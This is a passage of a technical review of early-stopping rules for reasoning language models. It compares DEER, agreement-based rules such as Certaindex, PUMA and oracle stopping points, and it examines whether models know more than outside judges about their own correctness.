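They cite Yang and colleagues' 2026 conference version of DEER and use default settings. They don't mention the closing-marker condition that DEER's developers added for Qwen3. If they left it out, DEER's losses on the Qwen models may be larger than necessary.

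Most of the ten rules failed most often by stopping too early. Continuing can also lower accuracy, and to measure this the audit drew eight answers at each of many random points in a trace. Accuracy sometimes fell between an earlier point and a later one, and the average fall was about 1.2 percentage points larger than sampling noise would produce. This effect is real but small compared with the losses in the table.

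### What repeated answers measure

Some of the ten rules look for agreement: they stop when successive trial answers are the same. The best-known version comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*. Certaindex is their measure of certainty, and Dynasor is the system that uses it to allocate computing power. Every 64 tokens, the software inserts a sentence that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", and the model fills in an answer. The rule then calculates

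*C* = (number of the last *w* answers that match the newest one) / *w*

and stops when *C* reaches a threshold. It disregards answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm". On three sets of mathematics problems, this saved distilled DeepSeek models 11–29% of their tokens at the same accuracy.

Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that, with enough agreeing answers, the current answer converges to the one that full reasoning would give. The proof assumes that the model's output probabilities eventually settle and that the run of answers is long enough to show whether they have, but it doesn't establish how long that run must be for any particular trace.

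Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, asked models for an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On mathematics problems, models typically reached their final answer after about 60% of the steps. This point can be identified only afterwards, because it is the earliest point from which the answer never changes again. A live stopping rule can check only whether the answer has changed recently.

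An early answer is a good guide to the final one when the model has little to work out. When Liu and Wang stopped QwQ-32B after a fixed number of matching answers, its accuracy fell from 98% to 59% on MATH-500 and from 76.7% to 20% on AIME. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0% with 45% fewer tokens.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) gives an example of how agreement between successive trial answers misleads. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is working on a MATH-500 problem whose answer is 46, and the software asks for a trial answer every 64 tokens. Ten times in a row, the model answers 37. A rule that requires three matching answers stops at token 256 and returns 37. One that requires eight would also return 37, at token 576. One that requires twelve would not stop during this run,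 and the model reaches 46 if it is left to continue.

Longer windows don't always help. In another trace, the same model gives 0 as its answer to the first 27 requests, up to token 1,728, and only later finds the correct answer, −24/25. In a third, the question is what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, and every trial answer for more than 1,200 tokens is the letter D, even though the problem isn't multiple choice. The model fills the answer slot with something that looks like an answer while it is still reasoning.

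To test this explanation, Mo and colleagues used two different wordings to ask for an answer at the same points in the same traces. If the model had settled on an answer, even a wrong one, both wordings should produce it. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Across all positions, the two wordings produced correct answers almost equally often, so the disagreement isn't due to one wording being defective. Early in a trace, much of a trial answer's content comes from how the software asks for it.

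Two annotators also labelled 134 cases in which the model repeated a wrong answer. They judged that the model had not yet converged in 57% of cases, that the format had produced the answer in 19%, and that the model had converged on a wrong answer in 25%. All these cases come from one model on one benchmark with short windows, where unfinished answers are most common.

Agreement is good evidence when the answers come from separate traces. Self-consistency, an older method, samples several traces and takes the most common answer, so the others can outvote a mistake in one of them. Successive trial answers, however, come from a single trace, and each prefix contains all the earlier ones, so a mistake near the beginning can affect every answer that follows.

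Stopping on agreement does harm mainly by cutting off reasoning that would have corrected a wrong answer. With a window of 12, the rule saved 32% of the tokens but stopped 216 times on an answer that the trace later abandoned. In 155 of those cases, the answer was wrong and the trace went on to the right one. In 45, the trace moved from one wrong answer to another, and in only 16 the stop preserved a correct answer that further reasoning would have spoiled. Some imbalance between lost corrections and preserved answers is expected because 93% of these traces end correctly, but the 155 lost corrections still matter. Widening the window to 24 reduced the share of stops on later-abandoned answers from 10.6% to 7.0%, but it also reduced the token saving to 13%.

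### A search through 3,520 rules

Stopping when answers agree might still work with better settings, so Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 combinations of window size, required share of matching answers, checking schedule, minimum length and filters for hedging or malformed answers. They replayed each combination on recordings from two models, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B, on three mathematics benchmarks with three runs each. The averages weight the resulting 18 sets of recordings equally.

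Before the evaluation, the researchers fixed three acceptance gates. Each gate sets a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum saving, with the trial answers counted against it, and requires a positive saving in most of the 18 settings. They call the sweep preregistered, meaning that they recorded the rules and gates, with a digital fingerprint, in their own code repository rather than an outside registry.

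| Gate | Maximum loss | Minimum saving | DEER | Smallest loss by any agreement rule with the minimum saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 0.33 points, 28.2% saved | 2.66 points |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 1.03 points, 29.6% saved | 6.17 points |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 2.75 points, 31.9% saved | 11.8 points |

None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate, and DEER passed all three. Among the 40 agreement rules that lost no more than a point, the best saved 0.2% of the tokens.

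The zero result is uncertain, partly because the development problems that decided it include only six from AIME. One lost AIME answer in one setting lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, which uses up nearly all of the conservative allowance. On the training problems, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of those also passed on the test problems. When Mo and colleagues counted every problem equally, the best rule within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

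DEER's advantage is more robust than the count of passes. On the training and development problems together, the smallest loss from any agreement rule was 6.0 points, for a 28% saving, while DEER lost 0.5. On two models not used to choose the thresholds, DEER lost at most 0.67 points and saved 27–32%. No agreement rule passed the conservative gate on either model, although a few passed the looser gates on the larger one.

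Nguyen and colleagues' audit found smaller gaps in the same direction. In mathematics and science, Answer Convergence was 1 to 3 points less accurate than DEER on four of five models and had a lower TITE on all five. The accuracy lost by stopping on agreement depends heavily on the settings. In Mo and colleagues' replay, Certaindex's default setting lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 56 points, whereas Min and colleagues found a 12-point drop with Dynasor on the same model and a different mix of benchmarks.

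DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it reads and when it reads it, and Mo and colleagues also separated these two differences. The table gives the largest saving each combination achieved while losing no more than one point of accuracy.

| Evidence | At the agreement rules' checkpoints | At DEER's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between trial answers | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence in a trial answer | 13.9% | 28.3% |

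The choice of checkpoints and the type of evidence both affect the saving, but only switching from agreement to confidence reliably reduced the accuracy lost by stopping early. For a 20% saving, stopping on agreement lost 6.2 points of accuracy at its own checkpoints and 10.2 at DEER's, while stopping on confidence lost 3.1 points at agreement's checkpoints and gained 0.1 at DEER's. Checkpoints therefore explain a good part of DEER's saving, but not its advantage in accuracy.

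The version of DEER that passed the gates was a variant called "trial-answer-submit", which, judging by its name, submits the trial answer itself. Mo and colleagues chose its threshold from 14 candidates. At the usual setting of 0.95, it lost 5.87 points and would have failed every gate. They also replayed plain DEER, which gained 0.8 points on Qwen3-8B with savings of 16% and lost 4.8 points on the DeepSeek model with savings of 20%. Averaged over the two models, plain DEER also fails all three gates. They could not run DEER-Pro, a calibrated version that needs several differently worded trial answers at each checkpoint, because their recordings had only one. The sweep therefore shows that confidence in a trial answer is enough for a safe rule on these problems, given a well-chosen threshold.

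Some of DTSR's lead over DEER in the earlier comparison may have come from a lenient setting for DEER rather than from self-evaluation being the better method. When Mo and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.95 to 0.995, the loss shrank from 5.87 points to 0.33, while the saving fell only from 34.8% to 28.2%. Half of the recordings came from Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Xiang and colleagues describe as overconfident.

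The sweep covers only competition mathematics, where trial answers are short. Mo and colleagues count the tokens the model writes for each trial answer but not the computation needed to reread the prefix, which is small only if the software can reuse its cache. They cite *A Cost-Aware Study of Early Exits in Reasoning Models* (Dong, 2026), in which a stopping policy saved 32% of the tokens with a reusable cache but used 121% more without one.

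### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

All of these comparisons assume that the model stops reasoning when the software closes its trace. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. They inserted the end-of-thinking marker where DEER or Dynasor signaled a stop and counted how often the model later wrote another one in the middle of its answer. With DEER, this happened on 1–2% of problems for Qwen3-14B and a small distilled DeepSeek model, 16% for a 14-billion-parameter distilled model and 34% for QwQ-32B.

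In the case examined in detail, the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the model never resumed when it had closed the trace itself, but it resumed about 40% of the time when DEER had removed more than 90% of the reasoning. The text before the second marker also looks like reasoning. It contains nearly all of the answer's uses of "Wait", and it tends to be longer where DEER had cut more (a correlation of 0.67). On AIME problems where this model resumed, its median length was 4,674 tokens.

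Counting only the tokens in the trace would record the tokens the model generates when it resumes reasoning as saved. Some of the accuracy may also come from the resumed reasoning rather than from a well-timed stop. Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the inserted marker, which made it resume much less often. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the 14-billion-parameter model had resumed its reasoning, accuracy then fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that the model had still been finishing its work on many of them. Accuracy on the other 401 problems rose by 3.2 points, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The model still resumed in some cases, so weak attention to the marker is probably only part of the cause.

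Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour by searching final answers for stray markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". These appeared after nearly half of the earliest stops on Qwen3.5-4B and almost never on gpt-oss-20b. This test is crude, since "actually" can appear in an ordinary answer. They also limited final answers to 2,048 tokens, so a model that resumed a long derivation could reach the limit before it gave an answer. This may explain part of the heavy accuracy losses on the Qwen3.5 models, especially for a rule like DTSR-1 that stops early.

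### Correct answers without enough support

A model can also stop early, give the right answer and leave a trace that doesn't justify it. This matters when people read the trace to check the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, score how well the truncated reasoning supported the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. They used up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers for each combination of model, benchmark and rule.

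Correct answers nearly always had weaker support when a rule stopped the reasoning early than with full reasoning. Across the four models tested on LiveCodeBench, support scores fell by 4 to 7 points with DEER and 10 to 17 with DTSR-1. On TruthfulQA, both rules lost between 10 and 32 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the rule with the smaller loss varied by model. DTSR-1 lost 20 points on R1-Qwen3-8B compared with DEER's 6, but on gpt-oss-20b DEER lost 19 and DTSR-1 lost 15.

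The judge often marked down full traces too. Among outputs that scored below 50, it attributed the low score to a missing derivation in 36% of the full traces, 39% of DEER's and 52% of DTSR-1's. DTSR's in-place form more often let the model stop before the argument was complete, even though DTSR checks whether the reasoning is sufficient to solve the question. The scores cover only the visible text, and a model may have reached its answer by computation that it never wrote down.

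### Waiting until the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues designed their rule, PUMA, around the difference between having an answer and having finished the reasoning. A small embedding model turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers and compares the newest step with the one before it. Because two steps can share a topic but contribute different things, Min and colleagues trained the model to distinguish steps that make progress from steps that restate or recheck earlier work. PUMA requests a trial answer only when the similarity exceeds 0.35, which it treats as a sign that the reasoning has become redundant. It stops the reasoning if the trial answer has high confidence and the next redundant step gives the same answer with nearly the same confidence.

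In the trace that answers 37 ten times, such a rule would provide grounds for continuing as long as each new step still added something. Conversely, a model may keep repeating itself without ever becoming confident enough to stop. For these cases, PUMA has a fallback that can end a trace of more than 50 steps after several redundant steps in a row, with a lower confidence requirement of 0.8.

Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy rose by 2.2 points, nearly all of it from a ten-point rise on AIME 2024, or three more problems solved out of 30. A language model that judged the retained reasoning gave PUMA's traces 54.8 out of 100 for justification, compared with 51.8 for full traces and 46.7 for DEER's.

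Removing parts of PUMA gives some idea of what each contributes on that DeepSeek model.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the redundancy check | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without agreement between answers | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence requirement | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Dropping the confidence requirement reduced accuracy most, but it also made the rule stop much sooner. Dropping agreement lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and saved only 2.2% more of the tokens, so agreement seems useful alongside other evidence. This is compatible with the failure of Mo and colleagues' 3,520 rules, which used agreement without measuring the model's confidence or its progress in reasoning.

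PUMA did somewhat worse in the replays by Nguyen and colleagues, who reused its original detector on newer models. In mathematics and science, it lost 2.5 to 3.7 points on four of the five models and 15 points on Qwen3.5-4B. It was more accurate than DEER on three models and less accurate on two, and its TITE was lower on every model except Gemma.

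## What a judge of unfinished reasoning has to estimate

The stopping rules in these replays all rely on signs that the current answer is good enough, such as the model's confidence in it or how long it has stayed the same. None of them predicts what the model would answer if it continued, which also matters when deciding whether to stop. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Jianghong Zhou, Hao Rong and Chen Lin, November 2026) explains why a judge needs both pieces of information. It also reports that a perfect judge could raise the accuracy of small models solving mathematics problems by only about two percentage points.

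### Commitment and verdict

The *commitment* is the probability that the answer given if the model stopped now would be correct. The *verdict* is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Let *H*ₜ be everything the model has written up to step *t*. Let *A*ₜ be 1 if the answer it would give at that step is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *Y* be the same for the final answer. Then:

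commitment: πₜ = P(*A*ₜ = 1 | *H*ₜ)

verdict: Φₜ = P(*Y* = 1 | *H*ₜ)

Stopping raises expected accuracy exactly when πₜ is larger than Φₜ. Besides the trace, πₜ depends on how the software asks for an answer, and Φₜ depends on the sampling settings and token limit under which the model continues.

Suppose traces A and B each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer. A's current answer has a 75% chance of being right, perhaps because the model has solved the problem but is about to start a long check that it often gets wrong. B's current answer has a 25% chance of being right, perhaps because the model is halfway through a calculation and a trial answer would be mostly a guess. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points for A and lower it by 25 points for B. A judge that only forecasts the final outcome gives both traces the same score, so it can't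 make the right decision for both.

### Why an exact verdict has no predictable direction

A judge that tracks an exact verdict over time cannot predict when it is about to fall and stop then, because the verdict's expected next change is always zero.

Suppose the verdict is 50% and the next paragraph can go one of two ways. With probability 0.6, the model finds a useful simplification, after which 70% of continuations end correctly. With probability 0.4, it makes a sign error, after which only 20% do. The verdict will therefore move to 70% or 20%, but its average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before. The two must match, because the original 50% was already an average over these same continuations. In general,

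E[Φₜ₊₁ | *H*ₜ] = Φₜ.

A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *When should one stop the most exciting game?* (2026) models the win probability in a game as a martingale between 0 and 1. If a team tends to lose leads, an accurate forecast accounts for that from the start. Similarly, if a model tends to abandon correct answers as it keeps reasoning, an exact verdict is already lower for that reason. A steady verdict is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

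The commitment can have a predictable direction, which Zhou, Rong and Lin call drift:

*b*ₜ = E[πₜ₊₁ − πₜ | *H*ₜ].

Drift is positive when the next step should improve the current answer and negative when it should make it worse. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the commitment and the verdict are equal. On average, then, the commitment has to move from its present value to the verdict, and the drift still to come adds up to the difference:

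Φₜ − πₜ = E[*b*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁ + … | *H*ₜ].

In trace A, the remaining drift totals −25 points, which stopping avoids. Across many traces, a stopping rule's accuracy gain over full reasoning is the average of πₜ − Φₜ at the points where it stops.

These results hold for an exact forecast that uses the whole trace so far. The verdict probes that Zhou, Rong and Lin trained on hidden states had AUROCs of only about 0.74, and their scores moved in partly predictable ways. The researchers could not tell whether the predictability came from errors in the probes or from information missing from the probes' inputs. Their main measurements avoid the problem by letting the model continue and checking its answers.

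### A price on tokens

If each further token costs λ, measured in accuracy, the value of continuing to the end becomes

Φₜ − πₜ − λ × (expected number of further tokens).

Suppose the current answer is 98% likely to be right, and the model would write another 400 tokens to reach a final answer that is 99% likely to be right. If every 200 tokens must add at least one percentage point to be worthwhile, 400 tokens must add two. They would add only one, so stopping is better even though continuing would improve accuracy.

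The formula compares only stopping now with running to the end, but the best stopping point may lie between them. If the commitment's accuracy is 60% now, will be 80% after the next paragraph and will be back at 60% by the end, the gap between commitment and verdict is zero, yet the judge should wait one paragraph and then stop. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) handles this with the standard equation for optimal stopping. At each step, it compares the accuracy available now with the value of writing one more step and then choosing again, after subtracting a penalty for that step.

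They also prove that a threshold on the probability that the current answer is correct can do arbitrarily badly, even when the judge knows that probability exactly. Their construction reverses traces A and B, with equally good current answers but different futures. Suppose both answers have a 1% chance of being right and each further token loses 0.1 points. In one trace, one more token makes the answer certainly correct, while in the other, 1,000 more tokens lead to a wrong answer. Continuing only the promising trace scores about 50 points on average. A threshold has to treat both traces alike, so the best it can do is score 1 point by stopping both. Real traces are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that a judge of the current answer leaves out how much further reasoning would help.

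### What each judge estimates

Most of the judges described so far estimate only one side of the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues even define the judging part of an early-exit method as the part that estimates whether the current prefix is enough for a final answer.

| Evidence | Closest target | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a trial answer | Commitment | Whether continuing would improve the answer |
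| A score for sufficiency | Commitment | Whether continuing would improve the answer |
| Agreement between trial answers | Whether the answer will change | Whether the answer is right |
| A probe trained on final correctness | Verdict | How good the answer is now |

A judge can estimate these targets wrongly. Confidence matches the commitment only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses "commitment" differently, to mean the point at which a model's preference among possible answers settles, and finds that a model can settle early on a wrong answer. A probe's target depends on its training labels. If the labels record whether the answer at each checkpoint was correct, the probe estimates the commitment, even if it reads the same hidden states as a verdict probe.

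A judge can instead estimate whether stopping would change the final answer. *ESTAR* (2026) calls a stopping point safe if the answer there equals the answer at full length. The chance of a change is useful to know because stopping can alter accuracy only when the two answers differ. If that chance is 3%, stopping lowers expected accuracy by at most three percentage points. The agreement rules in the replays, however, used only the answers so far, and a model could still correct its answer after giving the same one ten times in a row.

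Sometimes the judge needs only one of the two estimates. If the commitment is 98%, continuing can add at most two percentage points, whatever the verdict. This helps explain why a strict confidence threshold worked well in Mo and colleagues' replay without any forecast. If the verdict is 2%, stopping can lose at most two points, so the judge can end the trace without examining the current answer. A confidence threshold alone would let such a trace run to the token limit. The judge needs both estimates for the cases in between.

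At least one method estimates both the commitment and the verdict. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) attached a small trained module to three Qwen3 models. From the trace so far, the module forecasts the chance of a correct answer after 0, 512, 1,024 and so on up to 8,192 more tokens. The forecast at zero estimates the commitment, and forecasts at longer horizons come closer to estimating the verdict. On the 4-billion-parameter model, stopping with these forecasts used 26% less computation than fixed token limits at the same accuracy. However, the module sometimes overestimated the benefit of further reasoning, which wasted tokens. The stopping rule also assumes that the system can discard a new answer if it is worse than the old one, so the rule counts possible improvements but not the risk of losing a correct answer.

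OS-Pruner estimates neither probability separately. Ehab and colleagues trained it to choose between stopping and continuing, with a reward of accuracy minus a penalty for tokens used. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it averaged 71.1% accuracy with 3,671 tokens, while a probe with the same architecture that predicted current correctness averaged 70.8% with 4,272. On gpt-oss-20b, a verifier like FlashThink's, which judges only sufficiency, did about as well as OS-Pruner (82.9% with 2,181 tokens, against OS-Pruner's 82.7% with 2,189). The comparison somewhat favours OS-Pruner, because the other methods had only five possible thresholds, all between 0.7 and 0.9. A judge that accounts for the future can do better in practice, but the difference is usually much smaller than the theorem suggests.

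### How often continuing loses a correct answer

To measure the gap directly, Zhou, Rong and Lin ran a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and requested a trial answer every 512 tokens. They selected the point of the first correct trial answer in each trace, if it came by token 2,048, without looking at how the trace ended. The model then wrote four new continuations from each of the 379 selected points.

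Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Continuing can improve accuracy only where the trial answer is wrong, so these 379 points, where it was already right, are the most favourable ones for stopping.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended in a wrong answer, 47.9% of the new continuations were correct, compared with 98.0% at the other points. In a larger sample of eight traces for each of 367 problems, 3.4% of traces reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these traces. A judge might therefore learn to recognise risky cases, but it would have few examples.

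Some of the losses may come from the token limit. In an earlier experiment at the same 12 points, 85 of 96 continuations were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens, so the software forced an answer. The model may have been partway through a recheck that it would have completed correctly.

### A false hint

In another experiment, the researchers separated commitment from verdict by inserting a false correction at 90 of the points with a correct answer. They added a sentence, written as if the model had found an earlier error, that gave a specific wrong answer. At 60 points, the model had given that wrong answer to the same problem in other runs. At the other 30, the wrong answer was the correct whole number plus one.

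When the software asked for an answer straight after the hint, only 32.2% of answers were correct, and 64.4% repeated the wrong answer planted in the hint. When the model continued reasoning instead, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, almost the same as the 94.4% without a hint. A vaguer hint, which claimed there was a mistake but named no other answer, had little effect on either the immediate or the final answers.

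A rule that submits the current answer at that point would usually submit the wrong one. We don't know whether DEER would stop there, because the researchers did not save the token probabilities needed to calculate its confidence. The result fits Mo and colleagues' evidence that a trial answer can depend heavily on the text just before it. Here, the model seems to have copied the most recent number when it had to answer immediately and rejected that number when it had room to check.

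### Accuracy curves and the traces that remain

Arguments for early stopping often start from a graph of accuracy against reasoning length. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes the usual shape as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises and then falls. If the graph includes only traces still running at each length, accuracy can fall without any answer getting worse.

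If three of four running traces have correct answers and two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. This survivorship effect matters here because traces on easy problems tend to finish early.

Zhou, Rong and Lin separate this effect from real changes in the answers. Let *M*(*T*) be the accuracy of trial answers at length *T* among traces still running. Between *T* and a later length *T*′,

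*M*(*T*′) − *M*(*T*) = (change in accuracy, from *T* to *T*′, of the traces that reach *T*′) + (accuracy at *T* of the traces that reach *T*′, minus accuracy at *T* of all traces running then).

They added up both terms over 512-token intervals between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in the curve | Change in answers | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | −8.3 points | +8.5 points | −16.8 points |
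| DeepSeek 7B | −4.4 points | +20.0 points | −24.4 points |

In all 11 combinations of model and setting, including tests on OlympiadBench and with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the answers in the surviving traces improved, but changes in which traces remained lowered the average. The curve fell in ten of the 11 combinations and rose by 7.1 points for Qwen3.5-2B. With the 16,384-token limit, the 7.9-point improvement in answers was uncertain, with an interval from −4.4 to +21.8.

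Survivorship doesn't explain every report that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* made a model keep thinking past the point where it would have stopped. Accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Traces can't drop out of this average by finishing early, so the fall reflects worse answers. But an early-exit judge acts before the model's own stopping point, and this reasoning was forced past it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also reports that prolonged reasoning lowers accuracy on some simple tasks.

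### How much a perfect judge could gain

To find the upper limit for stopping rules, Zhou, Rong and Lin built an oracle with access to the correct answers. It stops each trace at the earliest correct checkpoint, or lets the trace run to the end if no checkpoint is correct.

| Model | Full reasoning | Oracle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 110 traces | 77.3%, 2,808 tokens | 79.1%, 1,713 tokens | 1.8 points |
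| DeepSeek 7B, 80 traces | 77.5%, 3,015 tokens | 80.0%, 1,836 tokens | 2.5 points |

Each gain amounts to two traces, so the exact figures are very uncertain. The 39% token saving is far larger. None of the practical rules that the researchers replayed improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The replay couldn't include confidence-based exits such as DEER, and checkpoints 512 tokens apart are too coarse for some of the other rules.

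Other oracles show much more room for improvement. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, stopping at the first correct trial answer raised Qwen3's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7%. That oracle checks after every line, and the traces averaged 372 lines, so it has many more chances than the oracle in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues to count a lucky answer as a solution. The paper argues that luck is not the main explanation, because on questions with images, models lost correct answers more often in free-form questions (24%) than in multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

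Guan and colleagues reduce the role of luck by drawing 16 answers at each point. Their models had up to 32 billion parameters and a thinking limit of 32,768 tokens. Accuracy was 72.3% with full thinking, about 81% when each trace stopped at its best point, and about 76% when 16 traces for the same question shared one token limit. The shared-limit result averages over 256 answers, so luck inflates it much less. The average loss after the peak was under two points on MATH-500, similar to the gain from Zhou, Rong and Lin's oracle, but 12.4 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The two-point ceiling may therefore be specific to small models working on mathematics with short budgets.

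Even in Guan and colleagues' broader data, the possible saving in tokens is larger than the possible gain in accuracy. Stopping each trace at its best point matched the accuracy of full thinking with only 14.2% of the thinking tokens. A better judge would thus mostly save more tokens at a given accuracy, and a fair comparison of self-judgement with designed thresholds or separate judges has to hold accuracy roughly equal.

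Stopping rules that work without the correct answers usually give up some accuracy to save tokens. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tuned a learned stopping rule to lose at most 5% of all questions that full reasoning gets right. On free-form mathematics with Qwen3, the rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than a fixed limit held to the same standard, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning.

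## Whether a model knows more about its own correctness than an observer does

A judge of unfinished reasoning needs evidence about the current answer and about where the reasoning is heading. The case for self-evaluation depends on the model having some evidence that an observer lacks. Its network may contain signs of doubt that a judge would miss by reading only the text. If there are no such signs, the best judge is whichever model recognises mistakes most reliably, and there is no special reason to pick the one that wrote the reasoning.

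Direct tests have found that models have little private information about whether their answers are correct. Models are slightly better than outside observers at predicting whether they will recall a fact, but they have no consistent advantage in mathematics, the subject on which researchers have tested most stopping rules. These tests used short answers or predictions made before any reasoning, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether a model can tell when to stop reasoning.

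### How to test for private information

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early study of self-evaluation, introduced two measures that later work still uses. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, after it is shown the question and that answer. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model predicts whether it can answer a question before it tries. Models did fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but this alone doesn't show that they have information an outsider lacks, since an outsider can also tell a hard question from an easy one.

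The test for private information therefore needs two predictors of the same answers. One has access to the model that produced them, while the other is a different model that sees only the text. Researchers often use a probe for this, which is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the hidden state, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A self-probe uses the hidden states of the model whose answers it predicts. An external probe uses those of another model that has read the same text. If the self-probe does better, the first model's network probably contains something that the text doesn't.

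Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, apply a similar standard to anything a model reports about itself. They count a report as introspection only if the model's method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did. Temperature is a hard case, though, because software applies it after the network has run. Correctness depends on what the network has learned, so it is more plausible that a model has a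 private signal about it.

### Two models judge themselves and each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had models judge both their own answers and each other's. The models wrote out full answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The researchers fine-tuned each judge on roughly 10,000 of one model's answers, marked right or wrong, and tested it on about 3,500 more. In one version the judge saw the question and the answer, while in the other it saw only the question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

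| Model that answered | Judge | AUROC, question only | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better judge of both models in both versions. When the answer was shown, Qwen judged Llama's work far better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%.

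Comparing the average of the two self-judgements with the average of the two outside judgements removes this difference in strength, because each model then judges once on each side. Self-judgement is ahead by about 0.01 AUROC when the judge sees only the question, and behind by about 0.02 when it also sees the answer. Two pairs of smaller models show similar leads without the answer (0.009 and 0.005), and the one smaller pair tested with the answer shows a deficit of 0.014. Each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.01, so the small leads could easily be noise. The deficits make sense if a model that answered wrongly because of a mistaken belief still has that belief when it checks the answer.

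Xiao and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with accuracy, which is less informative here than AUROC. When the judges saw only the question, they predicted whether Llama's answers were correct with 77.6% and 78.2% accuracy. Always answering "correct" would have scored about 78.3%, so the two judges can match on accuracy because neither improved on that.

Fine-tuning might also have hidden a private signal, so Xiao and colleagues had each of five models judge five sets of answers without that fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every set, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844, and its lowest AUROC was on its own answers.

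These results led them to train a single judge, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. On Llama3-70B's answers, the judge reached an AUROC of 0.849. Llama3-70B, which is almost nine times the judge's size, reached 0.788 when trained to judge itself. On Qwen3-8B's answers, the judge reached 0.867, compared with 0.835 for the same model trained only on its own record. The judge also worked on two models not in its training data.

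Some of this skill comes from recognising how models phrase answers that are likely to be wrong, and some from knowing which questions models often get wrong. An outsider can learn both from records. The skill transferred less fully to a new kind of question, the trivia in the TriviaQA dataset. The judge still ranked answers well there, but its calibration error was 0.105, and reducing that to 0.031 required labelled examples from TriviaQA.

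### A small advantage in recalling facts

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can miss private information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An outside model with a good signal about its own success can therefore predict the other model's success too.

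They trained probes for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether each model would answer correctly, using its hidden state at the end of the question, before it had written anything. Across all questions, only Gemma predicted its own success on factual questions better than the best outside model did, by about 0.02 in AUROC. No model had an advantage in mathematics.

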